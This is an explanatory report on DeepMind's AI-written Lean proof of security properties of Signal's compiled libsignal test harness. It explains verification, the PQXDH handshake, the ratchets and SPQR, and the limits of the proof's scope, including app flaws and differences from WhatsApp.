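# Google DeepMind's AI-written proof of Signal's encryption code: what was verified, how, and how to judge it

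## What DeepMind announced and the ideas needed to judge it

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its AI agents had written a computer-checked mathematical proof about the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a messaging app with end-to-end encryption. This means that only the people in a conversation can read it, not the servers that carry it. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced the proof on the company's blog. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, gives the technical account. All nine of its authors work at Google, six of them at Google DeepMind.

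AlphaProof Code is a framework in which several AI agents, with some human guidance, write specifications and proofs about software. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to libsignal, Signal's encryption library. They proved that the compiled machine instructions of a small test program linked with the library provide certain security guarantees in a chat between two people. An outsider cannot learn the secret created by the opening handshake, and each person can tell that a message came from the other. Earlier messages stay secret even if somebody later steals the keys (forward secrecy), and new messages become secret again some time after the theft (post-compromise security). These guarantees depend on stated assumptions about the attacker and about the underlying basic ciphers and signature schemes.

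None of the nine authors works at Signal. Schock (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code*, for a German technology site, that Signal's staff gave feedback on the method. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, welcomed the result. In *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, VPNLab's editorial team (2026) quoted him as having "even greater confidence" that the code protects users' privacy as promised.

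DeepMind presents the work as research, and Signal's users have nothing new to install. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, excerpts a WIRED article that calls the work a sort of proof of concept, done in four weeks. WIRED reported that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal they examined. They released the specifications and the proof for others to inspect and reuse. Llewellyn Williams reported in Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) that DeepMind regards the result as a step and expects wider use to take more research and engineering.

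### Proof compared with testing

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or design meets a precisely written requirement. Most software is never formally verified. Chaudhuri and colleagues name testing, bug hunting and code review as the main sources of assurance today. These methods check only some of the things a program can do, while a proof has to cover all of them.

A small function shows the difference. Suppose it should strip the sign from a whole number, so that 5 and −5 both give 5. The obvious code flips the sign of any number below zero and returns any other number unchanged. If whole numbers are stored in 32 bits, as in many programs, they run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart. In ordinary processor arithmetic, flipping its sign gives the same negative number, so the function is wrong for one of its 4,294,967,296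 possible inputs.

A tester who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad one. A colleague reading the code may well miss it too, because the rule is correct for the numbers taught in school.

Somebody trying to prove that the result is never negative has to argue as follows:

- If the input *x* is zero or more, the function returns *x*, which is not negative.
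- If *x* is below zero, the function returns −*x*. This is positive in 32-bit arithmetic for every negative *x* except the lowest.

The second case can't be proved, and the step that fails shows where the bug is. The programmer can either fix the code or leave it unchanged and add to the claim the assumption that *x* is not the lowest number. With that assumption the proof is correct, but it doesn't protect a larger program that passes the lowest number to the function. The assumptions in a security proof therefore deserve as much attention as the theorem.

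A computer could try every input if there were only four billion, but this soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a messaging program handles keys and messages much longer than those numbers. In security, some inputs also come from an attacker, who is looking for a case that the testers missed.

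Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore see a limit to finding and fixing bugs one at a time, even when advanced AI does the searching. They write that a proof excludes every bug or attack that would violate the proven properties. It doesn't exclude anything else, so a proof that the sign-stripping function never returns a negative number doesn't show that the function is fast, that its timing doesn't leak its input, or even that it gives the right answer.

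### Specifications, Lean and the kernel

The last of those gaps is easy to overlook. A function that ignores its input and always returns 0 also never returns a negative number. To rule it out, the requirement must be that the result is not negative *and* equals either *x* or −*x*. A precise statement of this kind is called a specification, and whoever writes it decides what the eventual theorem means. For a security property, the specification must also describe what the attacker can read, alter or steal, and when, along with the assumptions the proof may use.

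The specifications and proofs for Signal are in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean in 2013, had earlier created Z3, an automatic solver that Microsoft used to find thousands of defects. But according to the Lean project (2026), a small edit to the code could break Z3's proofs about whole programs. Lean instead lets an author steer the proof with commands called tactics, such as "split this into cases", which it turns into a fully explicit proof object. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that object against the rules of logic and the statement it should prove, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

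The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, which is what makes AI authorship acceptable. For example, one way to prove that 91 is not prime is to give two factors, 7 and 13, and have a checker multiply them. The factors may come from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a language model that is wrong most of the time. The checker rejects 7 and 12, because their product is 84, and accepts 7 and 13, whatever mistakes the model made before finding them. A proof about encryption code has far more steps, but it is checked on the same principle. An unreliable author wastes computing time on failed attempts but does not get a false theorem accepted.

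DeepMind's earlier system AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. Language models that reason in ordinary prose had shown promise in mathematics, but Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explained that people found it hard to verify their reasoning. Chaudhuri and colleagues also rely on Lean for the Signal work, and count a proof from their agents only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

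One remaining risk is that the kernel is itself a program and could contain a mistake. Programmers have therefore written several kernels independently, in different languages. The Lean project points out that a disagreement between two kernels reveals bugs that neither would catch alone.

The other danger is a correct proof of the wrong statement, which a second kernel would not catch. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes this problem in a neighbouring project, in which coding agents moved CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. An agent can mistranslate a theorem and then prove the mistranslation, and Lean will accept the proof because it has no record of what the original theorem was meant to say. In the Signal project, the same mistake would produce a valid theorem about a weaker guarantee than the one users care about. Catching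 it depends on human review of the specifications. Models helped draft them, and Kohli and Chaudhuri write that human experts reviewed every one.

### The size of the proof

The proof is about 6.5 million lines long, according to the paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues, but reports of the announcement give different figures. The body of Kohli and Chaudhuri's post, which Schneier quotes, gives "over six million lines of Lean", which agrees with the paper but is less precise. The post's summary, which search engines and social networks tend to display, gives "over three million lines", which is true but less than half the total.

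Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, objected to the proof's length. He compared it with a paperback of roughly 10,000 lines and asked who was going to read it all. By his measure the proof would fill about 650 paperbacks, and probably nobody will read them all. If the kernel is sound, nobody has to, because the kernel checks every line. People do have to read the part that the kernel takes as given, which consists of the specifications and a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does. Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 26,000 lines of it, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That would fill between two and three of Robinson's paperbacks, though formal definitions take longer to read than a novel.

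The length of the proof is also a poor guide to the strength of the result, which depends on what the theorem states and the thing it describes. A longer proof doesn't make a theorem any truer, and agents have little reason to be brief.

### Protocol, library, compiled program and app

Much of the coverage was imprecise on that last point. The website 9to5Mac ran the headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) named the protocol, as did the title of DeepMind's post. In these reports, "Signal" refers to four different things, and a proof about one does not automatically apply to the others.

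The Signal protocol is a design, separate from any program that implements it. It specifies which messages two devices exchange and how they compute their keys. In *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol*, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues (2016) listed WhatsApp, Wire and Facebook Messenger among the apps that follow it and put the total at well over a billion active users. They also proved security properties of the design as it then stood, a decade before DeepMind's announcement. They extracted an abstract description of the protocol from the code and analysed that description, so their theorems do not cover mistakes in the code, such as a missing signature check, which can make an implementation insecure even when the design is sound.

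libsignal is code, written mainly in the programming language Rust, that carries out the protocol. Here the gap between a proof and a working program opens up. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes the problem for an algorithm that has nothing to do with messaging: researchers prove a model correct, somebody writes the program separately, and one missed edge case silently cancels the guarantee. The sign-stripping function above is a case of this. Its rule is correct for the whole numbers of mathematics and fails on the numbers a computer actually stores.

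Processors do not run Rust, however. A compiler first translates the source code into machine instructions, rearranging and deleting steps to make the program faster, and an error introduced at this stage does not appear in the source code. Chaudhuri and colleagues reasoned about the compiled program, which is what runs. Its instructions are for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. It is a small command-line program, so EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) was one of the more exact headlines of that week (a "harness" is a program that exists to exercise other code). As EconoTimes noted, the harness does not include all of libsignal.

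The Signal app on people's phones contains libsignal and much else, including the screens, the contact list and message storage. DeepMind did not verify the Android or iOS app. VPNLab's editors report that the researchers expect their results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Even then, someone who has taken control of a phone can read messages on its screen without breaking any encryption. Another of Schneier's commenters raised this objection, and it is fair against anyone who concludes that the whole app is now proven secure, but it doesn't affect the theorems, which don't cover the whole app.

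The proof applies even less directly to WhatsApp. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, but VPNLab's editors stress that the proof concerns Signal's code and so provides no new information about WhatsApp's software. WIRED described the work as further validation of the cryptography in Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. That is defensible if "cryptography" means the design, and only as far as each app follows the same version of it.

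## How Signal starts a chat and keeps changing its keys

In the version of the Signal protocol that Chaudhuri and colleagues examined, a chat has two stages. During the opening handshake, PQXDH, two phones agree on a secret key. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing that key for as long as the chat lasts. Signal publishes specifications of both stages, which call the two people Alice and Bob and have Alice write first.

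### Agreeing on a secret in public

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets Alice and Bob agree on a shared secret over a network where others may be listening. Each person picks a random private key and uses it to compute a public key that anyone may see. Alice combines her private key with Bob's public key, Bob combines his private key with Alice's public key, and both get the same secret.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret number using powers of 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Alice's private key is 7, and 5⁷ leaves 17, so 17 is her public key. Bob's private key is 3, and 5³ leaves 10, so 10 is his. Alice raises Bob's 10 to the power 7, Bob raises Alice's 17 to the power 3, and both get 14, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 17 and 10 has to find out which powers of 5 produced them, which is easy with a number as small as 23. Signal instead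 uses points on an elliptic curve, with 32-byte keys. Recovering a private key is then far beyond any ordinary computer, though a large enough quantum computer could do it.

Signal therefore also uses a key-encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, designed to resist quantum computers. Bob publishes a public key, and Alice's phone uses it to produce a random secret and a ciphertext. Only someone with Bob's private key can recover the secret from the ciphertext.

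Both phones also use a key derivation function (KDF), which takes a secret and some other input and returns bytes that look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret. Someone who steals the output can't compute the secret from it.

### The opening handshake, PQXDH

Bob's phone may be switched off when Alice first writes to him, so it uploads a supply of public keys to a server beforehand. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) specifies the following keys. The last letter of each symbol shows whose key it is.

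| Symbol | Bob's key | How long it serves |
|---|---|---|
| IKB | Identity key, which stands for Bob himself | Long-term |
| SPKB | Signed prekey, for Diffie-Hellman | Until Bob's phone replaces it, perhaps weekly or monthly |
| OPKB | One-time prekey, for Diffie-Hellman | One handshake |
| PQPKB | Signed quantum-resistant prekey, for the KEM | One handshake, or longer if the one-time supply has run out and the server gives out a "last-resort" key |

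Alice has an identity key too, IKA. The handshake then goes as follows:

1. Alice's phone fetches one key of each kind from the server and checks Bob's signatures on SPKB and PQPKB. If either signature is wrong, it stops.
2. It creates a new key pair for this handshake alone, with public key EKA (the "ephemeral" key). It also uses PQPKB to produce a random secret, SS, and the ciphertext that wraps it.
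3. It carries out four Diffie-Hellman calculations, DH1 to DH4, and feeds the results and SS into the KDF.
4. It deletes the ephemeral private key, the four results and SS. It sends Bob the two public keys IKA and EKA, the ciphertext, a note of which of his prekeys it used, and a first encrypted message.
5. Bob's phone unwraps SS, repeats the four calculations from its own side and arrives at the same key. If the first message decrypts correctly, it deletes the private halves of the one-time prekeys.

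The formula for the shared key is:

**SK = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4 || SS)**

SK is the shared key, and the sign || means that the phone joins the pieces end to end. With the usual 32-byte curve, the five pieces come to 160 bytes and the KDF turns them into 32. It also takes some fixed padding and a label naming the application and the algorithms. Each piece has its own job:

| Piece | Keys combined | What it contributes |
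|---|---|---|
| DH1 | IKA and SPKB | Ties the result to Alice's identity |
| DH2 | EKA and IKB | Ties the result to Bob's identity |
| DH3 | EKA and SPKB | Uses only keys that the phones later delete |
| DH4 | EKA and OPKB | Uses a key that Bob's phone deletes after this one handshake |
| SS | Wrapped for PQPKB | Adds a secret designed to withstand a quantum computer |

If the server has no OPKB left, the phones leave out DH4.

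An eavesdropper needs every piece to compute SK. Someone who records the handshake today and breaks all the Diffie-Hellman values with a quantum computer in twenty years will still lack SS. If the newer KEM turns out to be weak, the Diffie-Hellman values still protect the key. *The X3DH Key Agreement Protocol* (Marlinspike and Perrin, 2016) specified an older handshake for the same situation, which relied only on Diffie-Hellman values.

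The signature check in step 1 is necessary even though DH2 already ties the key to Bob. Kret and Schmidt explain that without it, a malicious server could give Alice prekeys of its own making, steal Bob's identity key later, and then compute SK.

### A new key for every message: the Double Ratchet

If Alice and Bob encrypted the whole chat with SK, a single theft of that key would expose all of it. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) specifies how their phones keep changing keys instead. The keys change in only one direction, just as a mechanical ratchet lets a wheel turn forwards but not back.

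The simpler half of the Double Ratchet is a chain of keys. Alice's phone holds a chain key for sending, and for every message it computes:

**(next chain key, message key) = KDF(chain key)**

The phone encrypts one message with the message key, then deletes that key and the old chain key. Bob's phone holds the same chain for receiving and takes the same steps. Because the KDF can't be reversed, nobody can use the current chain key to decrypt earlier messages.

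A thief who copies a chain key can compute every later key in that chain, just as Alice's phone does, because nothing new goes into the chain.

The other half of the Double Ratchet deals with this by bringing in new secrets. Every message carries, in its header, the sender's current public key for Diffie-Hellman. When Alice's phone sees a new public key from Bob, it does the following:

1. It combines Bob's new public key with its own current private key. The result starts a new chain for receiving.
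2. It throws away its own key pair and creates another.
3. It combines the new private key with Bob's public key. The result starts a new chain for sending.

Alice's next message carries her new public key, and Bob's phone goes through the same three steps when it arrives. Each reply therefore brings a fresh exchange. If Alice sends ten messages in a row while Bob is asleep, all ten belong to one chain, and the phones add no new secret until he answers.

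The phones don't use the Diffie-Hellman results directly as chain keys. Each phone also keeps a root key, which comes from SK at the start, and computes:

**(new root key, new chain key) = KDF(root key, Diffie-Hellman result)**

Every new chain thus depends on the whole history of the chat as well as on the latest exchange.

Networks lose and reorder messages, so each header also gives the message's number in its chain and the length of the sender's previous chain. If message 5 arrives before message 4, the phone computes both keys and stores the key for message 4 until that message arrives. Because a thief can take stored keys, Perrin and colleagues advise deleting them after a while and limiting their number, for instance to 1,000 per chat.

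### SPQR and the Triple Ratchet

Every fresh key exchange in the Double Ratchet uses Diffie-Hellman, which a quantum computer could break. An attacker could copy the keys on a phone today, record the encrypted traffic that follows, and store it until a quantum computer can recover each later private key from the public keys in the message headers. Perrin and colleagues write that the Double Ratchet's recovery gives no protection against this attacker.

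SPQR, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet, adds fresh secrets from a KEM. *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (Connell and Schmidt, 2025), the post that announced SPQR, explains why Signal couldn't simply put a KEM key in every message. In ML-KEM 768, the standardised KEM that SPQR uses, a public key takes 1,184 bytes and a ciphertext 1,088, compared with 32 for a Diffie-Hellman key. That is a lot of data for somebody on an expensive mobile connection. Sending a key with only every fiftieth message would save data, but an attacker on the network could spot the larger messages and drop them, so the keys would never change.

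SPQR instead cuts the key and the ciphertext into 32-byte chunks and attaches one to each ordinary message. It uses an erasure code, which produces extra chunks so that the recipient can rebuild the original from any large enough set. The public key fills 37 chunks, for example, and Alice's phone can keep generating more until Bob's has received any 37. To stop the exchange, an attacker has to block nearly every message from some point on, and Alice and Bob would notice that.

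Bob's phone would normally have to wait for the entire public key before it could answer. Connell and Schmidt designed an exchange that avoids most of this wait, which Schmidt (2025) specifies in *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol*. Bob's phone needs only 64 bytes from Alice's to compute about nine-tenths of the ciphertext: a short seed from the public key and a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the whole key. Alice's phone sends those 64 bytes first, in two chunks. It then sends the rest of the key in 36 chunks while Bob's phone sends the first 30 chunks of the ciphertext. Bob's phone then sends the last four. At one chunk per message, a new secret takes at least 38 messages from Alice and 34 from Bob, which is why the name includes the word "sparse".

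Connell and Schmidt describe simulations in which starting several exchanges at once produced new secrets sooner. But Alice's phone then had to store several private keys it had not yet used, and a thief who took them all could read more messages than before, so Signal chose the slower design.

Each completed exchange begins a new "epoch". Both phones mix the new secret into a root key that only SPQR uses and start new chains for sending and receiving, much as in the Double Ratchet.

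The Triple Ratchet is the two ratchets running side by side. The phones expand SK into two keys at the start, one for each ratchet. For every message, both ratchets supply a key, and the phone computes the key that does the encrypting:

**message key = KDF(Double Ratchet key, SPQR key)**

An attacker has to know both inputs. The Double Ratchet brings in new secrets quickly but does not protect against a quantum computer, while SPQR protects against one but works slowly.

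Signal began rolling this out in October 2025. If one person's app is too old to support SPQR, the chat falls back to the Double Ratchet alone. The phones settle whether to use SPQR in their first exchange of messages and can't fall back later. An attacker can't force a fallback by removing the SPQR data, because the receiving phone would detect the change. Connell and Schmidt wrote that Signal would eventually require SPQR in every chat.

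### Four security properties

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved formal versions of four properties for this design as the compiled code carries it out. In words, they are:

- *Handshake secrecy*: if Alice and Bob complete a handshake with each other's genuine identity keys, an attacker who controls the network can't learn SK without stealing private keys that protect it. In the stricter form that cryptographers prefer, the attacker can't even tell SK from 32 random bytes.
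- *Message authentication*: if Bob's phone accepts a message as Alice's, then Alice's phone really sent that message to Bob in that chat, unless an attacker had already stolen keys that allow a forgery.
- *Forward secrecy*: an attacker who copies the keys on a phone at some moment can't decrypt earlier messages whose keys the phones have already deleted.
- *Post-compromise security*: an attacker who copies the keys at some moment, and afterwards only listens, can't decrypt messages sent after the phones have mixed in a new secret that the stolen keys don't reveal.

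All four depend on the identity keys being genuine. Alice gets Bob's key from the server, and a dishonest server could send its own instead. Kret and Schmidt therefore advise the two people to compare their keys by another route, for example by scanning a QR code when they meet. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* models the older X3DH handshake and the Double Ratchet in Verifpal, the company's teaching tool for analysing protocols. When the attacker could swap the identity keys, secrecy and authentication failed for all three messages. With genuine keys, the only failure was the authentication of Alice's first message, which remains incomplete until Bob replies.

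PQXDH protects the secrecy of today's handshakes against future quantum computers, but its authentication still relies on elliptic curves. Someone with a large quantum computer *during* a handshake could therefore work out Alice's private identity key and pose as her.

### An example: somebody copies Alice's keys

Suppose Alice and Bob exchange seven messages, which all arrive in order. Mallory, the attacker, records the encrypted traffic from the beginning. Just after message 3 she copies every key on Alice's phone, and from then on she only listens. She has no quantum computer. In the table, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are Alice's successive Diffie-Hellman key pairs, and b₀ to b₃ are Bob's. Bob's b₀ is the signed prekey from the handshake.

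| Message | Exchange behind its key | Can Mallory decrypt it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to Bob | a₁ with b₀ | No |
| 2. Bob to Alice | a₁ with b₁ | No |
| 3. Alice to Bob | a₂ with b₁ | No |
| *Mallory copies the keys on Alice's phone* | | |
| 4. Alice to Bob | a₂ with b₁ | Yes |
| 5. Bob to Alice | a₂ with b₂ | Yes |
| 6. Alice to Bob | a₃ with b₂ | No |
| 7. Bob to Alice | a₃ with b₃ | No |

Forward secrecy protects messages 1 to 3. Alice's phone has deleted their message keys and replaced the chain keys that produced them. The phone still holds the private key of a₂, so Mallory can redo the exchange with b₁. But to start message 3's chain, she would also need the root key from before the exchange, which the phone has overwritten.

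Message 4 continues the chain that message 3 began. Mallory has the current chain key, so she computes the next message key the same way Alice's phone does. Bob's reply, message 5, introduces a new key pair, b₂, but its public key is visible in the header, and Mallory combines it with the private key of a₂ that she stole.

When message 5 arrives, Alice's phone creates a₃. Mallory copied the phone before that key pair existed, and she never had the private key of b₂, so she can't compute the result of this exchange or read messages 6 and 7. She still knows the SPQR keys, since seven messages are far too few for a new SPQR secret, but the Triple Ratchet requires both keys and she now has only one. This recovery, called post-compromise security, took a message from Bob and then an answer from Alice. If Bob had not written for a week, Mallory could have read everything Alice sent him that week.

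The outcome changes if we alter the story a little:

- If message 2 had been delayed and a later one from Bob had overtaken it, Alice's phone would have stored the key for message 2. Mallory would have copied that key and could read the message.
- If Mallory had copied Bob's phone instead, message 1 might not be safe. Where the server had run out of both kinds of one-time prekey, Bob's phone could still hold all the private keys it used in the handshake, and Mallory could compute SK from them.
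- If Mallory keeps her recording until she has a quantum computer, she can also read messages 6 and 7, because the machine recovers the private key of a₃ from its public key. Messages 1 to 3 stay closed. Perrin and colleagues write that SPQR shuts out such an attacker after two new secrets. One may not be enough, because the stolen keys can include the private key for an exchange already under way. The second exchange alone takes at least 72 messages.
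- If Mallory interferes with the traffic instead of only listening, recovery may never come. She can use the stolen keys to pose as Alice and slip her own public keys into the chat, and as long as she relays every message, she can go on reading. She can also open new chats in Alice's name with the stolen identity key. Alice then has to replace her keys.

The table also covers only what Mallory can decrypt from the recorded traffic. If she copied Alice's stored chat history along with the keys, she can read messages 1 to 3 there, and changing the keys can't prevent that.

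## Which code was verified and which was left out

The theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues are about one executable file. VPNLab's editors report that the team compiled version 0.105.4 of libsignal and a companion library, spqr, for 64-bit ARM Linux with the standard Rust compiler. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, names the test program as libsignal-cli and puts the code at about 560 KB, or 140,000 machine instructions.

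The figures of 140,000 instructions and 560 KB are consistent, because each AArch64 instruction takes up four bytes. The 6.5 million lines of proof come to about 46 lines per instruction.

### Why the researchers used a test program

A library is a collection of functions for other programs to call, so it can't run by itself. A proof about machine instructions needs a complete program with a definite starting point. The Signal app is a complete program, but most of its code has nothing to do with encryption. A small command-line test program that sets up sessions and exchanges messages is also complete, and it has far less code to reason about. The drawback is that the proof covers only the parts of libsignal that the test program uses.

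Chaudhuri and colleagues write that their proofs apply to libsignal's "unmodified code". Researchers often rewrite a program in a form their tools can handle before they prove anything about it. *From Specs to Apps* (Said, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that reimplemented Signal in a restricted part of the TypeScript language. That version handled only one session at a time and left out the chains that produce a new key for every message.

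DeepMind's team instead started from Signal's own library and an ordinary compiler. "Unmodified" describes only the library, because the small program around it is new and isn't used for messaging.

### What the proof covers

EconoTimes describes the scope as session setup and message exchange between two people. That leaves out sealed sender (which hides the sender's identity from Signal's server) and the protocols that run on the server. VPNLab's editors and Antipov list most of the other exclusions in this table.

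| Part | In the proof? | What it does | What a flaw there could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening handshake (PQXDH) | Yes | Agrees on the first shared key | The key from which all later keys in the chat derive |
| Triple Ratchet | Yes | Keeps changing the keys | Messages sent before or after a theft of keys |
| Key generation | No | Produces random private keys | Keys that an attacker can guess |
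| Insides of the primitives | No | Carry out the arithmetic of ciphers, hashes, signatures and key exchange | Keys and messages, or a way to forge signatures |
| Group chats | No | Encrypt messages for several people | A whole group's messages, or a way for outsiders to post in it |
| Sealed sender | No | Hides the sender from the server | Who writes to whom, or a way to forge messages |
| Server-side protocols | No | Hand out public keys and deliver messages | A chat encrypted to an attacker's key, or records of who talks to whom |
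| Several devices per person | No | Keep a phone and a computer in the same chats | Copies of messages, sent to a device that an attacker has added |
| Side channels | No | Leak information through timing, power use and similar effects | Private keys, to someone able to take the measurements |
| Android and iOS apps | No | Store and display messages, and call the library | Stored messages and keys, or a message shown under the wrong name |

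Key generation and the primitives matter even if you care only about the test program, because the theorems assume both work properly. If a phone picked its private keys from a short, predictable list, an attacker could try them all and compute the shared key, even if every step of the handshake were correct.

The other exclusions don't affect the theorems but matter to people who use Signal. For example, the server could give Alice a false key for Bob. Until 2026 she could detect this only by comparing safety numbers with him, as Hess (2026) explains in *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats*. Signal has since added Automatic Key Verification, which checks for such swaps and is monitored by three outside auditors, one of them run by Hess's employer, the security firm Trail of Bits. Antipov notes that AlphaProof Code did not assess this feature.

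The server can also run out of a user's one-time prekeys, which weakens forward secrecy for the first messages of a chat. This weakness is outside the verified part of the design. *Prekey Pogo* (2025), a study of WhatsApp, rates the practical effect on confidentiality as modest. An attacker would still have to steal the victim's longer-lived keys, and the ratchet, which was verified, restores forward secrecy after the first round trip.

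A session is one handshake and the ratchet that follows it, and two people can have several sessions at once, for instance because one of them has a second device. Said and colleagues modelled this arrangement for Signal and WhatsApp and confirmed an earlier finding that one session can recover after a theft of keys while the conversation as a whole does not, because an attacker with a stolen identity key can open further sessions alongside it. A proof of post-compromise security for a single session therefore doesn't establish it for the whole conversation.

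### Signal's phone apps

The researchers extend the result to Signal's phone apps only if the apps use the protocol code unchanged. Even then, the phones run different instructions from the test program, because Signal builds its Android and iOS apps separately and a compiler may arrange the same Rust code differently for each system. The proof would have exposed any compiler error in the test program that broke one of the proven properties, but extending the result to a phone requires trusting the compiler. The proof is therefore strong evidence about the source code the apps share with the test program, but it does not prove those properties for the program on the phone.

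An app can also misuse a correct library. For example, forward secrecy depends on deleting old keys, but the app is responsible for storing the session keys. Said and colleagues found that Signal Desktop keeps them in an encrypted database on the user's computer. If an app kept old copies of such a database, a thief could find keys in them that the ratchet had already replaced.

Truong, Terzo and Paterson (2026), in *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal*, found two flaws that show how serious mistakes around the library can be. Both allowed a malicious server to insert messages into other people's chats:

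- *Usernames.* Signal introduced identities based on usernames in 2022, alongside those based on phone numbers. The way the Android and Desktop apps matched the two let the server insert messages into one-to-one chats under specific circumstances. Users saw an alert that the safety number had changed, but if they compared numbers, the numbers were correct.
- *Sealed sender.* Two errors in the Android app let the server insert messages into one-to-one and group chats at any time, without any visible sign. The flaw had probably been there since 2018. It came from missing key checks, and from information that got lost as one software component passed a message to the next.

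Signal fixed the username flaw two days after the researchers reported it and the sealed-sender flaw eight days after, months before DeepMind's announcement. Both flaws defeat message authentication from the user's point of view, since Bob sees a message that appears to be from Alice but that she never wrote. Both were in features that the test program does not cover, so DeepMind's theorems could have been true of the test program while Android users were exposed.

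The flaws also differed from app to app. According to a passage of the paper quoted in a forum thread, *[Patched] Message injection attacks against Signal*, the sealed-sender flaw did not affect Signal on iOS or Desktop. It did affect signal-cli, an unofficial client separate from DeepMind's similarly named libsignal-cli. Whisperfish, another unofficial app, had the username flaw. All these programs build on libsignal, so their differences are a good reason not to judge an app's security by its library alone.

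### Later versions of libsignal

libsignal changes quickly. Said and colleagues ran their experiments with version 0.88.1 and a test release of Signal Desktop from April 2026. By November, when DeepMind announced its proof of version 0.105.4, the middle number had risen by 17.

The theorems do not automatically apply to the next version. Even if Signal leaves the protocol code alone, a change elsewhere or a newer compiler can alter the instructions so that the proof no longer matches the program. Somebody then has to rerun the proof against the new build and repair the steps that fail. Outsiders can attempt this too, since the proof is public.

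Until someone does, the proof covers only the older version, and users of a newer one must rely on ordinary review for whatever has changed. The risk depends on the change. New code for profile pictures would hardly weaken the case that the encryption is secure, but a new rule about when to delete a message key could undo forward secrecy, and nobody could tell from the old proof.

### WhatsApp and Google Messages

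WhatsApp is a harder case because it doesn't run Signal's library as published. It has used a modified version of the Signal protocol since 2016, according to *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025). That study examined the compiled WhatsApp Desktop program and matched its function names with those in libsignal. The similar names suggest a common origin, but the functions may still behave differently.

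Antipov mentions an independent study from 2026 that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web, the version of WhatsApp that runs in a browser. *From Specs to Apps* fits that description. Said and colleagues used SpecMon, a tool that records an app's cryptographic operations and network messages as it runs and reports a violation if they don't match a formal model of the protocol. WhatsApp's source code is not public, so the researchers intercepted the relevant functions in the browser. They had the app start chats, send and receive messages, and handle messages that arrived out of order.

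They compared a WhatsApp Web version from November 2025 with Signal Desktop and found these differences:

| Feature | Signal Desktop | WhatsApp Web |
|---|---|---|
| Opening handshake | PQXDH, with a quantum-resistant key | The older X3DH, without one |
| Sealed sender | Yes | No |
| Read receipts | Go through the Double Ratchet | Stay outside it |

DeepMind's handshake theorems are about PQXDH, which this version of WhatsApp Web did not use. Those theorems couldn't apply to it even if the rest of its code were identical to Signal's.

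Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web also differ, less obviously, in how they handle read receipts. In the earlier example, Mallory could go on reading until Bob had sent a message and Alice had answered. In Signal Desktop, a read receipt can bring in a new key pair as a typed message does, so a chat may recover without Bob writing anything, whereas in WhatsApp Web he has to send something, such as a text or a reaction. Said and colleagues conclude that Signal may recover sooner after similar use. They don't show an attack based on this difference or conclude from it that WhatsApp is less secure.

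Their study provides some evidence in WhatsApp's favour. All the recorded runs conformed to the researchers' model, and the researchers proved that in this model the handshake authenticates the two people and keeps the first key secret. This evidence is weaker than a proof about every possible run, because monitoring can miss errors in parts of the program that the tests didn't reach. But unlike DeepMind's proof, it concerns WhatsApp's own software. The findings apply only to the browser version of that date, and WhatsApp may have changed it since.

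The 9to5Mac headline, which called both apps' encryption secure, is therefore wrong about WhatsApp and too broad about Signal. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's post is more precise: it refers to "the core cryptographic protections in Signal" and doesn't mention WhatsApp.

VPNLab's editors note that DeepMind's post names Google Messages as an app that the protocol protects. That statement is about the protocol's design, and the proof did not cover Google Messages either. Extending the result to the app would require showing that it runs the same protocol code and calls it correctly, or verifying the app's own compiled code. Google is well placed to do both because it makes the app and employs the team behind the proof.

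## Stating the goals: the attacker, the assumptions and the human review

With the test program chosen, DeepMind's team needed a definition of "secure" exact enough for Lean to check. Signal describes its goals in English, which leaves questions open. For example, forward secrecy means that earlier messages stay secret even if somebody steals the keys later. This is false if "earlier" only means that Alice sent the message before the theft. Bob's phone may have been switched off and still hold the keys needed to decrypt her message, so a thief who copies them can read it. Forward secrecy can hold if "earlier" means that both phones had already deleted the message's key. A specification has to state which meaning applies, which keys the thief takes and what she does afterwards.

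### How people and models wrote the specifications

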